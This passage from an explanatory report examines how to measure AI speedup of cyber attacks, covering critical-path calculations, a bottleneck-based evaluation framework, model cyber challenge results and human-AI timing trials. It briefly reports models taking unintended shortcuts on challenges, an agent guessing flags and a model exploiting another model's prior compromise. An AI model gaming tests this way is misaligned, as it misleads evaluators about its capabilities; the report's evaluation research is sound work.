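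*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most stages of an attack have required skilled people, and that replacing their labour with AI could produce far more attacks. The calculation shows that replacing labour in the technical stages does raise throughput, but only until decisions take up the operator's whole day. To raise it further, the crew needs to hire a second operator, let AI prepare the decisions so that each takes less time, or let the agents decide for themselves.

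Throughput could even fall. Wang notes that in chip design, agents can generate more variants than engineers have time to inspect, which may reduce the number of changes the engineers accept. Similarly, a crew whose agents break into hundreds of companies might spend its time sorting through worthless victims and complete fewer operations.

### When AI changes the operation itself

So far, only the durations of the stages have changed. A capable AI system might remove a stage. If the system finds a working password in a batch of leaked files, the crew doesn't need an exploit. If the password belongs to an administrator, the crew might also halve the time it spends moving through the network, and the operation would take 52.5 hours. That is a speedup of 1.90, which exceeds Amdahl's limit of 1.67 because that limit applies to speeding up one stage of a fixed method, and here the method has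 changed.

The change can also happen before the operation starts. States sometimes break into a rival's networks well in advance and stay there so that they can attack later. Lohn suggests that some states would have less reason to do this if AI let them mount an attack quickly when needed. Operations would then start at a different point, so comparing the old and new end-to-end times would mean little unless the evaluator included the earlier preparation.

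Speeding up one stage can also slow down another. Lohn suggests that more attacks might make it easier for defenders to trace and disrupt the attackers' infrastructure. The 10 hours for infrastructure would then grow as throughput rose.

Detection slows attackers most when it forces them to start again. Suppose defenders catch a human crew in 10% of its attempts, always just before it reaches its goal, and the crew has to repeat everything. By the same reasoning as for failed exploits, its operations take an average of 100/0.9, or 111 hours. Suppose a crew with AI is less careful and defenders catch it in 40% of its attempts. Its operations take an average of 64/0.6, or 107 hours, so the speedup is only 1.04.

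Starting from scratch is the worst case. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007), a paper about computer jobs interrupted by failures, distinguishes jobs that resume where they stopped from jobs that restart from the beginning. An attacker will often be somewhere in between, because the exploit still works but the attacker needs new servers and a new way in. If the crew repeats only infrastructure, access and movement, which together take 30 hours, the averages become 103 hours without AI and 84 with it, a speedup of 1.23. The 10% and 40% rates are invented. The true rates depend partly on how fast the defenders are, which has to be measured separately.

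### When the stage times are uncertain

Nobody knows the durations in a real operation as exactly as the table states them. The simplest way to see how much this uncertainty matters is to change one number at a time and recalculate. In each range below, the highest value is four times the lowest, and the calculation uses the sequential version of the example.

| Uncertain quantity | Range | End-to-end speedup |
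|---|---|---|
| Exploit development without AI | 20 to 80 hours | 1.29 to 2.06 |
| Human decisions | 40 to 10 hours | 1.43 to 1.67 |
| Success rate of each independent AI attempt | 25% to 100% | 1.32 to 1.56 |
| Task speedup | 5 to 20 | 1.47 to 1.61 |

The time exploit development takes without AI matters most in this example, and the task speedup, which most tests try to measure, matters least. An evaluator with a limited budget would do better to time more people working without AI than to find out whether the AI is ten or fifteen times faster. The ranking could differ for another operation, particularly one where the task speedup is small.

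Changing one number at a time misses the effect of changing several together. Suppose exploit development without AI takes 20, 40 or 80 hours and human decisions take 10, 20 or 40, with every combination equally likely. The nine speedups run from 1.22 to 2.24, with a median of 1.56. AI shortens the operation by at least a quarter in seven of the nine combinations, so the chance of a reduction that large is about 78% under these assumptions. Reporting that probability conveys the uncertainty better than reporting the median alone.

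With more stages, a computer can do the same calculation by simulation. It draws a random duration for each stage from a plausible range, works out the length of the critical path with and without AI, records the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. Within each run, stages that AI doesn't affect should have the same duration with and without it, or random differences will look like an effect of AI. If a well-defended target slows down several stages at once, the simulation should draw their durations together, so that they tend to be long or short in the same runs.

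GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* recommends this kind of simulation for large public projects. It warns against concentrating on the critical path in the original plan, because almost any task can end up on the critical path when durations are uncertain. It also recommends calculating how many days each risk adds by itself, which shows which risks to address first. An evaluator can use the same calculation to find which stage to measure more carefully.

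These simulations can be informative and still be inaccurate. GAO ran one for a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas, using 20 risks that it drew up with the help of 14 experts. The simulation found that the project was very unlikely to meet its official deadline of 29 August 2011 and had an even chance of being finished by 1 March 2012. The government accepted the building on 14 December 2011, though the simulation had given no more than a 10% chance of completion by then. The analysis correctly predicted an overrun but overestimated its length. And those experts could inspect the plans and talk to the builders, while someone who models an intrusion usually has to estimate the stages from outside.

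A simulation is also only as accurate as its diagram. GAO cautions that a summary with too few tasks can hide the points where parallel paths meet, and six stages is very few. A single stage, such as "movement through the network", might include three separate pauses for approval. The evaluator can check how much the diagram matters by running the calculation on two or three versions, for example with infrastructure set up before, after and alongside the exploit. If the speedup varies more between diagrams than within any one of them, the evaluator should find out how attackers order their work before timing anything else.

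## Choosing which bottleneck tasks to test

Timed tests with skilled people are expensive, so an evaluator can usually afford only a few. The tasks most worth testing are those that delay real operations and that AI might shorten. Rodriguez and colleagues developed their framework at Google DeepMind to find roughly this kind of task. They worry about a "cost collapse", in which AI lowers the cost of the stages that have so far limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. They therefore designed the framework to find expensive stages, which are often, but not always, slow.

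### From past attacks to a score

The framework's main idea comes from inflation statistics. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, the way statisticians track the price of a basket of goods.

The first step is to fill the basket. The team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with databases of past incidents. It then picked types of attack that are common, do serious harm and seem likely to benefit from AI. The basket has seven:

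- phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers
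- zero-day attacks

The second step is bottleneck analysis, which identifies the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. The team went through detailed real-world attack timelines from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and listed the hurdles for each type of attack. These lists are too long to show which tasks to test. The malware list covers most of the attack, including writing the malware, hiding it from security software, delivering it, keeping it on the machine and communicating with it. The lists also don't show how large each hurdle is, so the team surveyed experts.

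In the third step, the evaluator builds a test for each bottleneck in a simulated network, with realistic difficulties such as noisy data and active defences. In the fourth, the evaluator combines the results into a "cost differential score", meant to measure how much a model could change the cost of the attacks in the basket. The paper gives no formula for this score. To support a claim about speed, an evaluator could average the end-to-end time saved on each type of attack, weighted by how common that type is.

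### How experts divided up thirteen attacks

The survey covered thirteen damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. Ten offensive security experts from Google each reviewed two attacks. They estimated how many days of work each stage would take an expert of median skill at Google to repeat without AI tools. They gave ranges rather than single numbers, rated their confidence, and also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker might need. Seven attacks had two reviewers. The other six each had one, and a second expert commented on that reviewer's estimates.

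The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit or malware | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on Objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys data | 5 | 18% |
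| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to run code | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the malicious code to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Command and Control | Communicates with the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |

Rodriguez and colleagues say the averages cover only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck. That can't be true of the percentages, because four of the seven are below the 10% cut-off for a bottleneck (Exploitation is 9.82% before rounding). All seven add up to about 100%, so they almost certainly cover all thirteen attacks.

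Weaponization cost $206,700 on average, or about five months of one expert's work at that salary. Reconnaissance cost $44,800, or about one month. Actions on Objectives averaged $525,000, but nearly all of that came from SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that spread through updates to widely used network software. Without SolarWinds, the average falls to $16,500 and the stage's share falls from 18% to 11%. An evaluator who trusts these estimates would start with Weaponization and Reconnaissance.

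### Google's results, 2025 and 2026

The first model tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, in early 2025. The 50 challenges came from a private collection built by the company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. It could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The published results include success rates but not completion times.

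The model's success rate was 40% for operational security (staying hidden and hard to trace), 30% for malware development, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got the syntax of a command wrong, or kept trying small variations of one generic idea. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did best at operational security because those challenges depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so this ranking is probably out of date.

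By November 2025, the hard challenges left little room to measure further progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 11 out of 12, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Two of the 11 solutions involved an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges as intended.

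Google had also made the test conditions more generous. It counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it allowed 10 to 30 attempts for Gemini 2.0 Flash but 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, it has a 33% chance of solving the challenge within 20 attempts and a 78% chance within 75. But extra attempts don't explain the rise from six to 11, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts, more than Gemini 3 Pro. More steps per attempt and a web search tool may explain some of the rise.

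Google had expected the challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones. Each simulates a whole attack, for example reconnaissance, an exploit, exploring the network and then a second exploit. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. A model can evidently do nearly every task in a set separately and still fail to combine such tasks into a whole attack. There was therefore no end-to-end time to measure for Gemini 3 Pro working alone, although people could still have used it to speed up individual tasks. Outside testers found that it was faster than human baselines at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering and well-defined use of tools, but Google DeepMind published no figures for this.

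Google's next model cards give conclusions but not the number of challenges solved. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reported that the model was more capable in cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. Its Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for the cost of computing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both report that the model remained below the critical level in additional cyber tests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September. Its safety summary for the model "cannot rule out various thresholds", according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, but that phrase alone doesn't show how Argon did on the cyber challenges.

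The score of zero out of 13 is also a year old. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had solved nine of ten longer attack tasks from Irregular at least once. Those were different tests, but they make it unsafe to assume that current models fail at chains of tasks.

### A rule for choosing

To test a claim about speed, an evaluator should prefer tasks that take up a large share of the critical path, that AI could plausibly shorten, and whose completion someone can verify.

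The first two conditions can be combined to estimate the hours saved. If the stages run one after another, a task that takes h hours and becomes s times faster saves h × (1 − 1/s) hours. In the invented 100-hour operation, a tenfold speedup saves 36 hours on exploit development but only nine on reconnaissance. Nobody knows s before the test, so the evaluator should use a generous estimate. Any task that would still save little time can be dropped.

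The third condition is about whether the task can be tested, not whether it matters. If a task has no clear end, two people can stop timing at different points and report different speedups for the same work.

The table applies the rule to nine tasks. The ratings are judgements, and some would be different for another attacker or defender. For instance, an attacker who uses known flaws spends no time on discovery.

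| Task | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Share of the critical path | Could AI shorten it? | Can someone check the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | The tester receives the software | A second person reproduces the reported flaw | Large if the attack needs a new flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse engineering | The tester receives the compiled program | The tester has correctly answered questions set in advance | Medium | Yes | Yes, if the questions are good |
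| Exploit development | The tester receives the flaw and the exact target version | The exploit works repeatedly on fresh copies of the target | Large | Yes | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | The tester receives the target's name | The tester has found the facts that the next stage needs | Medium to large | Yes | Only on an invented target with known facts |
| Scanning a network | The scan begins | The last result arrives | Small | Hardly | Yes |
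| Encrypting files | The first file changes | The last file changes | Small | Hardly | Yes |
| Alert investigation | The alert appears | The analyst gives a correct verdict and names the affected machines | Large if alerts queue | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator planted the incident |
| Patch testing | The patch arrives | The tester correctly approves or rejects it | Medium to large | Yes | Yes, with a mix of good and faulty patches |
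| Patch installation | Someone approves the patch | The last machine in scope runs the fixed version | Large | Partly | Yes |

The choice of event that starts the clock can greatly change the result. If timing had started when a Capita analyst opened the ticket, it would have left out any part of the 58-hour delay that the alert spent in the queue. An AI system that reads alerts as they arrive might save most of that time, even if it takes as long as a person to investigate each one.

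The stop event matters most for vulnerability discovery, because reporting a flaw takes almost no time if the flaw doesn't have to be real. If the clock runs until a second person has reproduced the flaw, the measured time includes time spent on false alarms. It must also include all the work that went into each result. When Google DeepMind (2026) tested 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model for finding flaws, it let an agent call the model up to five times for each final report. Timing only the best call would make the system look faster than it is.

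Each task also needs its own test, because AI may be much better at one task than at a closely related one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and security, had success rates of 88.2% on a benchmark for finding flaws, 54.8% on one for exploiting them and 71.0% on one for fixing them, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Some of the gap may reflect differences in how hard the benchmarks are. Success rates also don't measure speed, and a model that usually succeeds can still be slow. Google's teams have seen Carbon spend days on a bug.

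Scanning and encryption are the easiest tasks in the table to time, but they are among the least useful to test. Ordinary software already does both, and they take up little of most attacks. In the Capita attack, the ransomware stage took less than 3% of the total time. Deciding what to scan and working out what the results mean can take skilled people much longer, and the table counts that work as reconnaissance.

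The two patching tasks are separate because different things delay them. AI could write and run the tests itself, but it can shorten the wait for a permitted restart only by persuading somebody to allow an earlier one.

### Finding the next bottleneck

Once AI shortens a task, the other tasks make up a larger share of the operation, so the list of bottlenecks changes. The survey's averages give a rough idea of how much. If we treat them as one typical attack and suppose AI cuts Weaponization to a tenth of its length, its share drops from 36% to about 5%, below the cut-off. Reconnaissance rises from 19% to 28%, Exploitation from 10% to 14%, and Delivery from 8% to 12%, which makes Delivery a new bottleneck. An evaluator who kept testing Weaponization would be measuring progress on a stage that no longer matters much.

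The evaluator can do the same with clock times by putting the new duration into the model of the operation after each test, recalculating the critical path, and applying the selection rule again. In the parallel version of the invented operation, this shows that the crew now waits for its servers instead of its exploit.

However, the recalculation can only find bottlenecks that are in the model. Attack infrastructure, stealth and approvals are easy to leave out because none of them has its own stage in the seven-stage chain. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to list the tools, skills and resources that an attack needs to succeed. Estimating how long each item on the list takes to obtain, and to replace after a defender blocks it, should reveal some of the missing delays.

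A trial run can reveal other bottleneck tasks. The evaluator gives a team the finished result of a known bottleneck task, such as a working exploit for a test network, and watches where the team has to wait next. This costs less than building a faster AI system and shows the most that such a system could speed up the team's work.

Each of the missing delays then needs a clock:

- For infrastructure, the clock can run from the moment defenders block the team's servers until the operation resumes from new ones.
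- For stealth, the team can do the same task twice on equivalent networks, once with no defender and once where an alarm ends the attempt. The difference in time is what the team pays for staying hidden.
- For approvals, the clock runs from the request to the answer, with a separate record of how long the person actually spent on it.

The time a real approval takes is the hardest of these to reproduce, because volunteers in an exercise don't risk prison or a diplomatic crisis. The evaluator may have to try several assumed approval times.

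Defenders' bottlenecks move in the same way. If AI investigates alerts within minutes, the next delay may be finding someone authorised to disconnect a machine. If AI tests patches overnight, the patches may still have to wait for the next permitted restart.

### Problems with choosing this way

The survey counted days of labour, which are a poor substitute for elapsed time because they leave out waiting. Suppose again that the 20 hours of human decisions in the invented operation are two hours of attention and 18 of waiting. If one person does all the other work, decisions take up 20% of the elapsed time but only two of the 82 working hours, or 2.4%. The 10% rule would drop them from the list, although they are the second-longest item in the operation. Counting labour can also make a stage seem longer than it is, since ten people who share a 30-day job equally may finish it in three days.

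The survey is still of some use for studying speed, since most of the expensive stages probably take a while. But evaluators should ask different questions. For each stage, experts could estimate the hours of work, how many people can share it, the waiting time, and what must finish before it can start. Evaluators could then check the total against Mandiant's timelines, though these cover only what defenders were able to see.

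The estimates are also subjective. All ten experts worked for the same company, and some of them had to judge attacks by foreign intelligence services from the outside. Lohn mentions earlier work in which estimates of what offensive operations cost varied by a factor of a million. Some of that variation must come from real differences between operations, but such a wide range is still a concern. Letting experts see each other's estimates can correct mistakes, but it can also bring the estimates closer together without making them more accurate, so evaluators should keep the original ones.

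Choosing a task requires much less precision than calculating a speedup. If exploit development takes between 20 and 80 hours and everything else takes 60, its share of the total is between 25% and 57%, and it belongs on the list either way. If infrastructure takes between five and 20 hours and everything else takes 90, its share is between 5% and 18%. The choice then depends on where in that range the true figure falls, so another expert's opinion is worth paying for. The assumed salary doesn't affect the shares, because it multiplies every stage equally.

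A harder problem is that attackers may work differently with AI. The survey covers attacks from 2010 to 2023 and assesses the resources they would take without AI, so by design it identifies bottlenecks for attackers without AI. Attackers with AI may skip some of those stages, as in the earlier example of a password found in leaked files. The record of AI misuse is more recent but has its own bias. An important part of it comes from Google's observations of how state-backed groups used Gemini. These observations show what the groups asked Gemini to do, which may differ from what succeeded and from what they do with models Google can't observe.

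Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the basket. They also propose using their results to help red teams (hired attackers who test an organisation's defences) imitate attackers who use AI. These exercises could also help testers choose tasks. If a red team is free to pursue its goal however it likes, testers can use a log of its hours to see which tasks it skips and which new ones replace them. A small part of the testing budget should go to those new tasks, even before they appear in real incidents.

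The last problem is that the selection rule favours tasks that are easy to score. Hacking challenges contain a hidden text, called a flag, that proves the solver got in, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts. There is no comparable check for deciding whether an odd log-on justifies a phone call at night. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations gave exploitation much attention but often neglected evasion and persistence, which mean staying undetected and keeping access. Gemini 2.0 Flash did comparatively well in those neglected areas. Google's two sets of challenges point to a similar danger, since 11 of the 12 separate tasks were solved but none of the 13 whole attacks were.

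An evaluator can limit this by ranking tasks on the first two conditions before considering the third. If a task near the top has no obvious end, the evaluator should define one. For an investigation, the evaluator can plant an incident and write down in advance what a sufficient answer must contain. Two experts who don't know whether AI was involved can then decide when each answer meets that standard. If this fails, the task should stay in the model with a wide range around its estimated duration.

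The evaluator should also report how much of the operation's elapsed time the tested tasks cover. In the 100-hour operation, tests of reconnaissance and exploit development would cover 50 hours. Any claim about the whole operation would still depend on estimates for the other 50 hours, even if the tests were very precise.

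## Timing one task with and without AI

The simplest way to measure task speedup is to have three groups do the same task: people with their ordinary tools, people with those tools plus AI, and AI alone. Comparing the first two groups shows how much AI speeds up a person. Comparing the first and third shows how much time an attacker would save by handing the task over to AI completely. All three groups are worth including because a person can slow an AI system down as well as speed it up.

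### Who does which task

The evaluator should decide at random who gets AI. If people choose for themselves, those who are already good with AI will mostly choose it, and the test will partly measure differences between the people in the two groups. In a small test, random assignment can still put most of the experts in one group, so the evaluator should first sort people by skill and then randomize within each skill level.

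Another option is for each person to do a randomly chosen half of the tasks with AI and the other half without. A fast worker then contributes equally to the results with and without AI, so the test needs fewer people. But nobody can do the same task twice, because the first attempt would make the second easier.

The tasks have to be new to both the participants and the model. Peters (2025), a software engineer, tested models on five sets of security tasks, most of them public, and thought it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data. Models also searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, reduced both risks by holding a university hacking contest with 17 previously unpublished challenges.

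Somebody should also solve every task before the test begins. Peters found that some tasks in existing collections could not be solved in the form he received them. An unsolvable task adds failures to every group and hides any difference between them.

### What the clock includes

The work needed to set up an AI system varies widely. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two public contests in March 2025 that they opened to AI teams. One team, CAI, had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, and another entrant had spent 17. Petrov and Volkov's own organisation, Palisade Research, entered Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent, with instructions for solving such challenges. In the first contest, Palisade's agent and CAI's each solved 19 of 20 challenges. In the second, CAI's solved 20 of 62 and Palisade's solved five.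 About two thirds of the challenges in the second contest required working with outside machines, which Palisade's setup couldn't do.

If CAI had used its agent only for the first contest, the preparation would have added 25 hours to each challenge and eliminated any speedup. Spread over 10,000 challenges, it would have added three minutes to each. The evaluator should therefore report setup time separately and state how many tasks it is spread over.

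The time for a task also includes the time people spend waiting for the AI and checking and correcting its work. If an analyst spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, 50 minutes waiting and 20 minutes checking the result, the task has taken 80 minutes, although only 30 of them needed the analyst's attention.

An AI system's speed depends on how many copies run at once. In Petrov and Volkov's first contest, Anthropic's model Claude kept level with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Anthropic attributes part of that speed to running several copies of Claude on different challenges at the same time. Running copies in parallel raises throughput but not task speedup, so the evaluator should start a separate clock for each challenge.

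Evaluators usually limit an AI run by tokens instead of time. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would need almost seven hours to write 2.5 million tokens. Ten copies sharing that budget could write them in 42 minutes, if the work can be divided. The results should therefore include the token budget, the number of copies and the clock time.

### Attempts that fail

Suppose ten people and ten AI runs attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Eight people finish in four hours each, and five AI runs finish in half an hour each. If the evaluator compares only the successes, AI appears eight times faster, even though half of its runs did not finish the task.

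One correction is to count each failure as the full eight hours. The people then average (8 × 4 + 2 × 8) / 10 = 4.8 hours, and the AI averages (5 × 0.5 + 5 × 8) / 10 = 4.25 hours.

That is too pessimistic if someone can notice a failed run early. Suppose it takes an hour to recognise that the AI has failed, and a person then needs the usual 4.8 hours to do the task. Half the tasks take 0.5 hours and the other half take 5.8 hours, for an average of 3.15 hours.

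| Method of counting | People alone | With AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 4 hours | 0.5 hours | 8 |
| Failures count as eight hours | 4.8 hours | 4.25 hours | 1.13 |
| A person takes over after one hour | 4.8 hours | 3.15 hours | 1.52 |

The last row assumes that people find the tasks the AI fails no harder than other tasks. If instead each attempt has a different target, and the two targets that people fail on are among the five that the AI fails on, the person who takes over needs 5.6 hours on average and the speedup drops to 1.35.

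The time limit also affects the result. Eight hours is only a minimum for an unfinished attempt, which might have taken nine hours or never succeeded. If the limit were 24 hours and nobody else finished, the averages would be 8 hours for people and 12.25 for AI, so AI would look slower. The evaluator can avoid depending on one limit by reporting the share of attempts that had succeeded by each hour. In the example, AI has finished half the tasks after one hour and people have finished none, but after eight hours people have finished 80% and AI still only half. An attacker with only an hour would therefore choose the AI, while one who needs to get into a particular system would want a person available as well.

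Ten attempts on each side are also too few to measure the speedup precisely. If we repeatedly draw ten people and ten AI runs at random from these results, with replacement, 95% of the draws give a speedup between about 0.7 and 2.5, compared with the measured 1.13. Most of that spread comes from the AI runs, which are cheaper to repeat. With a thousand AI runs and the same ten people, the range would narrow to roughly 0.9 to 1.4, which still includes 1, meaning no speedup.

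A comparison that counts only successful attempts leaves out the time lost to failures, which can be large. SC Media describes a case in which an AI agent tried to find the weakness behind a suspicious request from a cloud server. It worked for an hour and used its tools about 500 times without success. A human analyst found the weakness in about five minutes.

Some successes should not count either. One entrant in Petrov and Volkov's contest had to instruct its agent not to guess flags from their likely wording. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. A real attacker can benefit from finding a partly compromised system, but this head start invalidates a comparison between models. The evaluator should give every attempt a fresh copy of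 the target and decide beforehand which shortcuts are legitimate. If a run uses a forbidden shortcut, the evaluator can close the loophole, repeat the run and record how often this happens.

### What trials and contests have found

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that comes close to the first half of the three-group design. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the trial from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had eight hours to work through challenges that formed three attack chains and covered network operations, breaking into operating systems,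 and finding and exploiting flaws.

Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and people with a technical background were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, so AI may have had no effect on speed. On the easiest chain, AI also raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technical participants. If these extra finishers were less skilled than the rest, including them would have lowered the measured speedup. The trial provides little evidence about the harder chains, since almost nobody completed them with or without AI.

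The model refused some requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to ask again at least three times. The measured time should include this delay when the result is for these models and this kind of access.

Sperisen and colleagues, who had worked on the trial, later tested AI alone by giving the same challenges to Claude Code running two of Anthropic's newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the fees for all of them came to less than $20. A person gave it simple instructions and stepped in when a program hung, but supplied no real security knowledge.

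The AI took an hour on the harder challenges, and most people failed to finish them in eight, which suggests a speedup of more than eight times. But the models were newer than the chatbots the earlier participants had used, and they could also run commands themselves. The earlier participants had to do the work between the chatbot's replies. To separate the two effects, the evaluator would have to give people the new agent and give the old models the same ability to run commands. Including experienced attackers would also help, because they might have needed only an hour or two.

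Tang and colleagues ran a 24-hour contest whose results suggest that people can hold back a capable AI system. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and used an AI assistant. The researchers also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same challenges without human help. The best combination cost $96.32 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. Tang and colleagues report that advanced agents beat most human teams with about a fifth of the cumulative runtime. They found that weak instructions and missing context from the players often limited the assisted teams more than the model's reasoning did.

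This comparison probably favours the agents somewhat. The researchers picked the best of 12 after seeing the scores, and a human team's time in a 24-hour event may include meals and sleep. The assisted players could also choose among different models, so some of the gap may come from the model rather than the person. The study had no group of similar people working without AI, so it can't show whether the assistant sped anyone up.

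Earlier contests did include human teams. In the first of Petrov and Volkov's contests, 403 teams registered for 20 challenges in 48 hours. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the challenges, at about the same pace as the best human teams. Players on those teams attributed their speed to years of experience and knowledge of the standard techniques. An expert who recognises a puzzle can solve it very quickly, so an AI system that is much faster than an average contestant may be no faster than a professional. The challenges also suited AI, because the organisers had chosen types that it could solve on its own machine.

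In November 2025 a larger contest, NeuroGrid, gave teams 72 hours for 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams of AI agents with 958 human teams, using the median time of the teams that solved a challenge. It reports that AI teams were 1.4 times faster across all solving teams and 4.1 times faster among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all solving teams. The results might differ because a few very slow teams can raise an average without changing the median, but neither account gives enough detail to confirm this.

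The 4.1 figure should also be treated with caution. If the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the AI side had only about six teams. Teams' ranks also depended on their contest results, so the figure compares winners, not people of equal skill. Teams chose their own group. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, sells cyber training for people and AI agents.

It is also unclear how much human help the AI teams had. Hack The Box says they had people in the loop, but in *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), whose agent came fifth, says he solved nothing by hand. He started the agents, watched for them to stop and prompted them to try something else. Other teams may have done much more, so the contest's speedup mixes the effect of AI working alone with that of people using AI.

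Averaging speed ratios from several challenges can mislead. Suppose AI is four times faster on one challenge and four times slower on another. The ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125, so AI appears to double the speed. The geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 0.25, is 1, which treats the gain and the loss equally. An evaluator who cares about total working time should instead divide the total hours without AI by the total hours with AI.

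### Felt speed and measured speed

Experience with programmers suggests that security staff could be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, although asking them would be much cheaper than timing their work. In early 2025 METR, a research non-profit, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), which is a task speedup of 0.84. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the programmers nevertheless believed AI had made them faster.

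METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Its results look different:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Task speedup | Confidence interval for the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Ten programmers who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| New programmers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

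METR considers the second set of results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One mentioned avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours without it.

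Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours alone and two with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, a speedup of 1.38. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the study, the measured speedup is 1.

Unfinished work distorted the results too. Some programmers were less likely to complete a task if it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some wrote more documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other.

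The same thing could easily happen in a security test, where a specialist who normally uses AI to read compiled code may decline to spend two days doing it by hand. The evaluator can reduce the problem by setting the tasks instead of letting people choose, paying them well for a short and intensive test, and recording everyone who drops out after learning which group they are in. METR is considering both fixed tasks and shorter trials. However, tasks that an evaluator sets may be less like the participants' normal work.

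Surveys can still help find where people think AI saves time. In a survey about AI tools in March 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of what people produced. It calls such surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions. An analyst who now investigates twice as many alerts may well feel twice as fast, even if each alert takes as long as before.

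### Why a time horizon is not a speed

The best-known figures about AI and time in cyber security are time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour describes how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may take two minutes or five hours to do them.

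METR developed the method for software tasks, and Peters applied it to hacking. It starts from a formula that exam designers use to relate a student's ability to a question's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. The method measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. When θ equals β, the model succeeds half the time, and the time a person needs for a task of that difficulty is the 50% horizon.

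A model's horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is three hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at three hours, 2 to 1 at 90 minutes and 4 to 1 at 45 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 mean success 80% of the time, so the 80% horizon is 45 minutes.

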